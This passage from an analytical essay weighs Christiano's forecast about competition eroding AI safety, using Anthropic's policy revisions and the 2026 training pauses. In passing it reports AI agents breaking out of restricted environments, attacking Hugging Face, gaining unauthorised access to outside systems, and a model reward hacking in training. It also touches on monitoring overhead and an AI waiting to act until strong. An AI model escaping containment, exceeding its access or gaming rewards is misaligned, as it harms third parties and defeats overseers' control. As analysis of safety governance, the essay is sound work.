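| "Good chance" of handling a 10% gap | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| "Good chance" of handling a 10% gap | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| "Pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold gap | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| "Pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold gap | 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |

If society copes with a 10% gap, reading Christiano's forecast as 85% gives him a score about seven times as good as reading it as 60%. If society doesn't cope, the 60% reading scores twice as well. Admirers and critics can therefore wait for the outcome and pick whichever number suits them.

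More events of the same kind would normally show whether 60% or 85% was the better estimate. If the true rate is 85%, it takes about 20 independent cases before the evidence typically favours 85% over 60% by 20 to 1. But there is only one society, and it may face a large gap between safe and unsafe AI only once. A society that fails to handle a gap might also still have been able to handle it, so anyone scoring the prediction has to read Christiano's "can" as "will".

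### What an ordinary business would do

A company that drops a costly safety measure is acting as Christiano's forecast would lead us to expect, but rival views may lead us to expect the same. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the event favors the forecast over a rival view. It is the probability of the event if the forecast is right, divided by its probability if the rival view is right. Multiplying the old odds of the forecast against the rival view by this ratio gives the new odds.

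The most important rival view is that AI companies behave like other companies. Leike observed that even a monopolist would have reasons to avoid alignment methods with a high alignment tax. Customers value a weaker model less, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay means missed sales to people who would have bought the unaligned version.

A forecaster who knew only ordinary business would therefore expect AI companies to drop expensive measures that customers don't value and keep those that protect the companies from lawsuits. They would also expect the companies to weaken voluntary promises that became inconvenient, and to mention competitors when explaining why.

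Suppose a measure adds 30% to a company's costs. The popular version of Christiano's forecast assigns an 80% chance to the company dropping the measure within two years, and the ordinary-business forecast assigns 60%. If the company drops it, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, and an observer who initially gave the two views equal odds should put 57% on Christiano's. If the company keeps it, the ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, and the observer should put 33% on Christiano's. Keeping the measure is the more informative outcome because both forecasts made dropping it more likely.

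People who think that safety sells might give the company only a 20% chance of dropping the measure. If the company drops it, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, and someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give Christiano's view 80%. So the event is much stronger evidence against the view that safety sells than against the view that AI companies are ordinary businesses.

Better evidence comes from behavior that competition would explain and ordinary cost-cutting would not. Suppose a company with a long lead pays for a safety measure for three years, then drops it two months after a careless rival catches up, although neither the cost of the measure nor the demand for it has changed. If this sequence has a 40% probability on Christiano's view and 5% on the ordinary-business view, the likelihood ratio is 8, and even odds between the two views become 89% for Christiano's. It would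 be stronger evidence still if the company restored the measure once its rival agreed to adopt it too, since a company that only wanted to save money would have no reason to do that.

The same comparison applies when developers accept costly pauses. Ordinary companies recall defective products and stop production lines after accidents, so a pause counts against the forecast only to the extent that it exceeds what an ordinary company would do.

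Several similar events aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one. If five companies each drop a measure, each decision has a ratio of 1.33, and the decisions are independent, the combined ratio is about 4.2. If four of the companies copied the first, or all five responded to the same change of government, the combined ratio would be different and could be barely higher than for one company. The copying itself might be good evidence for a race to the bottom, but the scorer would have to show that it happened.

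### Whether present systems are a fair test

Christiano was writing about AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2016. In his early post on scalable control, he remarked that AI didn't yet seem to serve human values any less well than it could serve other values. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, he called AI control "currently a minor issue" and thought it unlikely to become relevant soon.

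Present systems are arguably not a fair test. The compounding argument concerns AI that gathers resources on a large scale, and a company losing customers over a cautious chatbot is weak evidence about that. Developers who drop a safety measure today may believe their model couldn't cause a catastrophe with or without it, and they might keep the same measure on a more dangerous model. The work that safety measures require will also change. People can check a chatbot's answer in a minute, but they might need months to check a research project that an AI carried out on its own.

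Christiano discussed a historical comparison that supports this doubt. Critics of his focus on existing technology said that a researcher with the same attitude decades earlier would have studied how to control expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, and that this work would do little good today. Christiano thought it would have been a pretty good use of time. But he accepted that its assumptions would have fit the AI of his own day poorly, and argued only that more abstract research was no better in that respect. What companies do about the safety of language models might be a similarly poor guide to what they will do about the safety of later AI systems.

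But Christiano also wrote in the same post that existing systems provide "some evidence about the character of future AI systems". *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* goes further and argues that researchers can use today's models to study scaled-down versions of the later problem, because these models already surpass people in some domains. Casper also rejects a sharp separation between present applications and existential safety.

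These arguments are about research, but a similar one applies to developers' behaviour. Many of the companies, investors and regulators making decisions about safety now will probably still be making them when AI is much more powerful, and they may keep their habits. Present systems have also come much closer to the ones Christiano had in mind. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could reasonably call AI control a minor issue.

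Present systems are a fair test of whether competition makes developers drop safety methods that put them at a disadvantage, at least for systems of roughly this strength. They are a poor test of whether unaligned AI would outgrow the rest of the economy, or of whether society could handle a tenfold gap. Even for developers' behaviour, it is hard to know in which direction the evidence misleads. Developers have less to fear from weaker systems, which makes it easier to drop a safety method, but they also gain less by skimping, which makes it easier to keep one. As systems get stronger, developers may become less careful if the advantage of skimping grows faster than the fear of disaster, or more careful if the fear grows faster.

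## Safety commitments dropped or weakened because of rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, dropped a promise to stop building more powerful AI whenever its safety measures fell behind. It gave competition as one of its main reasons, so this is probably the best public evidence for Christiano's forecast. Christiano had some influence on the promise, because Anthropic modelled its policy on a framework he was developing with ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities.

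### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. The policy required better security and stricter limits on use at each higher level.

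Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build models that its safety measures couldn't yet match. It planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" (computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, well short of 600.

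Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out lowering its standard because other companies' models were dangerous. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could then substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

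### The clause that let Anthropic follow a rival down

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic gave itself a much broader exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. The exception was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a footnote to a sentence about how the company approves policy changes. It applies if a rival passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

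OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for one company but can go badly wrong when several follow it. Suppose five companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attacker needs only one model without safeguards. Once the first company removes its safeguards, each of the other four can truthfully say that removing its own would add little risk. If all four do so, no company can remove the danger alone. The first would achieve almost nothing by restoring its safeguards, because the attacker could use any of the other four models.

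A company has a reason to lower its safeguards only if they burden it in some way, since a safeguard that imposed no burden would be worth keeping even if it achieved very little. So although Anthropic's clause doesn't mention this burden, it is a conditional plan to do roughly what the forecast predicts.

But the clause was only a plan. Williams and Freund describe invoking it as an option that Anthropic had in early 2026 and didn't take. The clause does show that Anthropic could imagine following a careless rival, which it had ruled out except in an emergency 13 months before adding the clause. If it had expected to keep costly safeguards whatever its rivals did, it could have left the 2023 footnote alone. Better evidence against the forecast would be Anthropic keeping its safeguards for years after a rival released a dangerous model without any, even if it lost customers because of them.

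### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A promise to delay remains only in an appendix about competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 roughly means those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

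| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
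| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | No commitment to delay |

The last row probably covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. It also covers cases where Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in, because the first promise applies only if the company has clear evidence of a lead. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell.

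Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from less strict safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only when the policy required it. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, but it makes a pause somewhat more likely than the table suggests.

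### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic kept the safeguards whose cost it knew and dropped commitments whose cost it could only guess.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include security against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had put these safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs".

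In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the security standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it. If everyone else's work stayed the same, that would increase staff by roughly 5–11%. This is only a rough guide to the extra cost of the safeguards, because some of those people would have been protecting trade secrets anyway and the figure leaves out the classifiers. But it is near the 10% gap that Christiano thought society had a good chance of handling. His forecast therefore gives little reason to expect Anthropic to drop these safeguards, and Anthropic has kept them. Anthropic also reported that "some" other companies had built similar classifiers for biological weapons, which suggests that some of its rivals had not.

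Anthropic never fully defined the requirements for the higher levels. It thought one company might be unable to meet them alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft. RAND had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

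If a safeguard is impossible, a promise to pause until it exists is a promise to pause indefinitely. A monopolist might keep such a promise for a while because it would lose only sales, while a company with close rivals would also lose its market position. So the technical difficulty and the competition probably had a combined effect, but the public documents don't show how much each contributed. No figure is available to support scoring this as the abandonment of a method with a tenfold cost.

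### Who decided, and why

Anthropic made this decision itself, and no customer, court or regulator required it. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

The company's explanation gives three reasons:

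- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action by everyone.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone.

The policy itself emphasizes rivals more. Anthropic called the situation a collective action problem, as Askell and colleagues did in 2019. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had also mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

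Even a company with no rivals would struggle to tell whether its model could really help someone build a weapon, so the trouble with the tests has little to do with competition. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Another reason for the change, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive comes partly from competition, because a pause is more damaging when rivals are close, but it also comes from having a company assess its own models.

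The timing suggests that the old thresholds were becoming inconvenient. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with the higher threshold for highly capable models. One would expect this of a company trying to escape a promise just before having to keep it, but also of one that had learned its threshold was too vague to use.

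This case still holds despite some coordination in the industry. Eleven other companies had published similar safety policies by early 2026, and laws in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents. But none of these arrangements would have made rivals stop if Anthropic stopped, since requiring every company to publish a plan mostly evens out the work of publishing plans.

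### Other commitments that Anthropic loosened

Anthropic has also loosened the policy for reasons that, by its own account, had nothing to do with rivals. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing the tests made them worse.

Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the month it activated them. The old standard excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state from the threats the safeguards had to stop. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the model. Anthropic argued that the change would not affect the risk significantly because so few employees could steal a model.

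Both changes made the policy easier to comply with, and the second came just as the requirement began to apply. Neither confirms Christiano's forecast, because both were ordinary administrative relief. But they show that Anthropic's commitments tend to loosen somewhat even when nobody mentions a competitor, so part of the February 2026 change might have happened anyway.

Version 3.0 promises a delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead, which is harder to explain as ordinary cost-cutting. A company that only wanted to save money would have little reason to promise an expensive delay in any situation. Suppose this arrangement has a 30% probability if competition is the main pressure on Anthropic and a 15% probability if Anthropic behaves like any other business. Someone who began with equal odds on the two views should then give the first 67%. This modest change should probably be even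 smaller, because the promise has cost Anthropic nothing so far.

The real test of Anthropic's promise would come if the company gained a clear lead with a highly capable model that it couldn't show to be safe. It would then have to accept an expensive delay or break the promise.

### A pledge and a method

Christiano's forecast concerns methods that make a system safer, such as ways of training it or checking its work, rather than companies' pledges about what they will do.

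By this standard, Anthropic abandoned less in February 2026 than the headlines suggested. It dropped a commitment to stop in circumstances that it believed hadn't arisen. Williams and Freund emphasize that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. Its classifiers kept running and its security standard stayed in force.

Christiano's efficiency gap can also be applied to a pause, although a pause doesn't align anything and developers pause because they don't have a method that works. While Anthropic paused, its customers would go on using its older, safer models, and rivals would sell newer and more capable ones. The efficiency gap would be the difference between the two, and it would widen every month. A company that promises to pause until its safeguards are ready is therefore promising to accept a gap of any size for any length of time. Christiano would have expected a company with close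 rivals to find that promise very hard to keep.

Pledges can also affect which safety methods get developed. Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, because it couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard without them. If a company no longer has to invent a safeguard before releasing its next model, it may never invent it, and outsiders won't know what safeguard they missed.

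The commitment most closely related to alignment applied at the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing "misaligned goals" and reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry do something similar, at the higher threshold. Anthropic still promises to publish reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, and these may contain much of the same analysis. It had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so it could evidently manage the writing, and the greater burden would have been having to stop if the case turned out to be weak.

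People also disagree about how much Anthropic had pledged. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called them "implied unilateral commitments". Williams and Freund think the exception for careless rivals had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and didn't correct it. If they are right, Anthropic gave up part of its pledge in a 2024 footnote and publicly dropped the rest in 2026.

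Anthropic replaced its pledge with one that depends on competitors. This favours Christiano's forecast, though only as evidence of how a company expects to behave. If the forecast were false, Anthropic might have kept the pledge, reached a threshold it couldn't meet, stopped for a year while its rivals carried on, and still been a leading developer afterwards. It might also have dropped the pledge because its tests were unreliable and replaced it with one that depended on better tests.

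### The defence that a lone pause helps the careless

Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company which stops alone makes the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

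This is almost exactly one of the premises of Christiano's forecast, that people who insist on safety measures that make them less competitive will lose influence to people who don't. Anthropic's decision isn't independent evidence for that premise, because the company acted on its belief in the premise and would have done the same if the belief were mistaken. If every careful developer believes this premise, each may drop the safeguards that make it less competitive before anyone finds out whether the premise is true.

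The defence also assumes that rivals would carry on. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if nobody pauses, 12% if Anthropic pauses alone, and 4% if its pause leads the others to pause. Pausing is then safer than carrying on if the chance that the others follow is above 25%. Anthropic gave no estimate of that chance. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

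Many other companies modelled their safety policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. That would be evidence of a race to the bottom, unless the companies were only responding to the same political climate. The pauses that several developers accepted later in 2026 are better evidence on whether a company that pauses falls behind its competitors.

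## Costly pauses that developers accepted

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed work on their most advanced models for safety reasons, even though they were close rivals. Christiano's forecast that developers will abandon costly safety methods applies only to large costs, so the pauses count against it only if they were expensive and rivals could exploit them. The popular version of the forecast leaves out this limit, and someone who believed it would not have expected the pauses.

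### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a small early case. Staff had been trying out a model trained to work for long periods on a single problem. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company suspended access. It restored limited access after writing new tests and adding monitoring.

On the same day, OpenAI shut down a software service it used for training, because it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A day later, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

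OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The reasons it gave were the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and monitored more of what its models did. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

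OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

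In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

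OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model, on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. The company said it had to weigh what the model could do against its unauthorized behaviour.

### What Anthropic stopped

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing records of its past cybersecurity tests. It found cases where its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. A week later, it disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

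Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the most detail. Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models stopped for several weeks, and Anthropic's own stopped briefly. For several weeks, Anthropic also stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. By the end of August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed manual review or a better monitoring program.

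The same post describes interruptions from before the summer's public incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features.

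These earlier steps are interesting because Anthropic took them before any public scandal. But a model that cheats in training is also a worse product, and stolen models would be a commercial disaster, so a company with no interest in alignment might have done much the same. The April freeze stopped changes to the environments, which is less burdensome than stopping training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give it time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).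 According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

| What the company stopped or delayed | Length | Did it follow an incident? | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Yes | Some research, under stricter controls |
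| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August, about 39 days at most | Yes | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes | Security tests |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Its researchers had raised concerns | Sales of other models |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Yes | Its own tests, after a brief halt |
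| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Yes | Other training |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No | Smaller-scale research |

### How the delays compare with Christiano's prediction

In his December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour, Christiano expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but rather subtle, and one to two years in his median bad case. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons. Alfour agreed with these figures. He attributed much of the expected delay to the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, being worried about the risks.

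The delays of 2026 are shorter so far. OpenAI's delays of 39 and 11 days total about seven weeks, if the August hold began on the earliest plausible date. Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks, after several weeks of training without its riskiest environments. Neither company's delays have clearly reached three months in total.

Adding the two companies' delays together would exaggerate the effect, since Christiano was predicting how much later powerful AI would arrive, whoever built it. Suppose the leading company delays its next model by six weeks and a rival four weeks behind keeps to its schedule. The world gets a model of that strength four weeks late, or one week late if the rival was only one week behind. Anthropic will also make up some of its lost time, because it is continuing smaller-scale research.

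METR interviewed Anthropic's staff, examined its internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, a company makes as much progress in 26 weeks as it used to make in 52. If it loses six of the 26 weeks completely, it still makes 40 weeks of progress by the old standard, compared with 26 at the old speed. So the delay cancelled less than half of what Anthropic had gained from working faster.

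Concern about AI has delayed leading developers, as Christiano and Alfour both expected, but the total delay so far is well below the smallest figure Christiano gave. This does not show that he was wrong, because he set no date by which the delay had to occur, and developers may pause again. A final judgment of his forecast would also require an estimate of when powerful AI would have arrived if nobody had worried about it.

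Another disagreement between them is easier to judge. Christiano expected conspicuous failures that would persuade leading companies to slow down. Alfour doubted this because he thought people would dismiss bad behaviour in laboratory demonstrations, and that a dangerous AI wouldn't misbehave in the real world until it was likely to succeed.

The attack on Hugging Face supports Christiano's view here. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in the real world, people found out, and OpenAI stopped some of its training. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted the review in which Anthropic discovered its own incidents. But the agents weren't trying to take over the world. An AI that wanted to take over could wait to act until it was strong enough, as Alfour feared, and nothing in 2026 rules this out.

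### How much developers spend on alignment

Alfour expected 1–5% of investment to go to alignment, while Christiano expected 5–50%, depending on how severe the risks looked. The ranges meet only at 5%, so a reliable figure for the actual share would show whose forecast was closer, but the companies' posts about the pauses don't include one.

The closest figure is an estimate in OpenAI's August post that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work being monitored. The monitoring programs check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful programs that examine what the model did. The addition is substantial, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI spends 20% of its budget on alignment. If the monitored work accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's budget before monitoring was added, monitoring would take about 2% of the new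 total, which is within Alfour's range. The share would rise to about 9%, within Christiano's range, if the monitored work accounted for half.

Even with a complete budget, Alfour and Christiano might disagree about which spending counts as alignment. Much of the work during the pauses was on security, such as isolating networks and repairing software, which limits the damage a misaligned model can do but doesn't make it better aligned. Alfour warned in 2022 that after a small accident, it is hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations. Christiano predicted that Alfour would say companies' investments weren't "real alignment". Both men would have to agree on a definition of alignment spending before anyone could score these predictions.

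The 20% figure is more useful for judging the forecast. It is well below the doubling of costs that Christiano thought society could perhaps handle, so OpenAI accepting it fits what he expected. It would still fail his stricter standard for research if it stayed at 20% as models improved. OpenAI hopes to avoid this by having AI models do most of the security work, so that its safeguards improve along with the models they protect against.

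### Why the pauses are weaker evidence than they seem

An ordinary company whose products had broken into other organisations' computers would probably have paused too, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI also had to secure its own research systems, which contain its most valuable secrets.

Suppose an ordinary business would have a 90% chance of pausing after such an incident, and a developer that behaved as the popular forecast describes would have a 75% chance, because it can tolerate a two-week delay. Someone who thought the two views equally likely before the pause should give the forecast a 45% probability afterwards. These numbers are invented, but a short pause after a public embarrassment would hardly change anyone's mind unless they expected AI companies to be far more reckless than that.

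OpenAI also kept selling its other models, and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra's abilities at a lower cost. Shelving Astra was still a sacrifice if it would have attracted customers whom Sol could not. But the loss is the difference between what OpenAI would have earned with Astra and what it earned without it, which is probably much less than the total revenue Astra would have brought in.

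The summer's pauses also overlapped. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, after its "bitter rival" OpenAI. If a company loses two weeks while its competitor is also interrupted, its competitive position may hardly change. The same alarming events therefore reduced the disadvantage of pausing for both companies. There is no sign that the companies coordinated their pauses, so the overlap doesn't void the forecast as a treaty would.

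Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence against the forecast, because no incident preceded it and OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic was willing to give up nearly half of such a lead or fall that much further behind.

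However, investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, after raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about the effect of a delay, since prices can jump for many reasons. But if investors reward a company for taking more care, the company may not have sacrificed anything.

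Amodei thinks being careful might benefit a developer through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he reports a similar effect among customers and in the press. If this works for expensive practices, Christiano's premise that unaligned systems are cheaper matters less, because a careful developer gets better staff and more customers in return for its higher costs. Amodei doesn't claim that it always works, and he describes the commercial race to the bottom as very real.

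Mowshowitz was sceptical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that didn't influence them, which would lead rival companies to overestimate its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to raise safety standards. He doesn't think running both races is worthwhile if the standards at the "top" are still too low.

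Amodei announced the delay before it was over, so the hardest part may still be to come. He said Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If a rival releases a much better model in January and Anthropic still waits another three months because its security isn't ready, that would be considerably stronger evidence against the forecast than anything that happened in 2026.

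### Why companies that pause also ask for coordination

OpenAI and Anthropic paused unilaterally, in the sense that neither made its pauses conditional on what anyone else did. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so its later pauses were not simply the result of that promise. Both companies still kept saying that they wanted to slow down together.

Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

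1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

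Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own, but Amodei wrote that the other steps required coordination. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Mills (2026) reported in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* that Altman was also open to slowing development voluntarily along with other leading companies.

This division of the measures roughly fits Christiano's forecast. Letting evaluators into the building is awkward and takes staff time, but a company can do it without falling far behind. Slowing down for a year would let its rivals overtake it. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. That happens to match the delay in Christiano's median bad case. But Amodei proposed to get the extra time through coordination, "without sacrificing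 commercial advantage".

A pause and a call for coordination by the same company can therefore be opposing evidence about whether it will slow down alone. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, it shows that it will accept a moderate disadvantage on its own. If it says that a much longer delay needs an agreement, it suggests that it won't accept a large one on its own. Anthropic's August post makes the same distinction between one company's decisions to put safety before speed and industry-wide arrangements to prevent a race to the bottom.

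Companies may have other motives for these appeals. A market leader might want rules that are harder for its challengers to follow, or might want a reputation for caution without slowing down. Amodei's proposals would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, not to smaller companies, which partly addresses the concern about challengers. The concern about reputation is harder to dispel, because a company that only wants credit for proposing a joint slowdown could publish the same essay as one that sincerely wants it to happen.

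So far, the companies have coordinated mostly on measures that don't slow them down. Under the White House accord of 29 September, a company that pauses still can't count on its rivals to do the same, so the accord doesn't invalidate the forecast.

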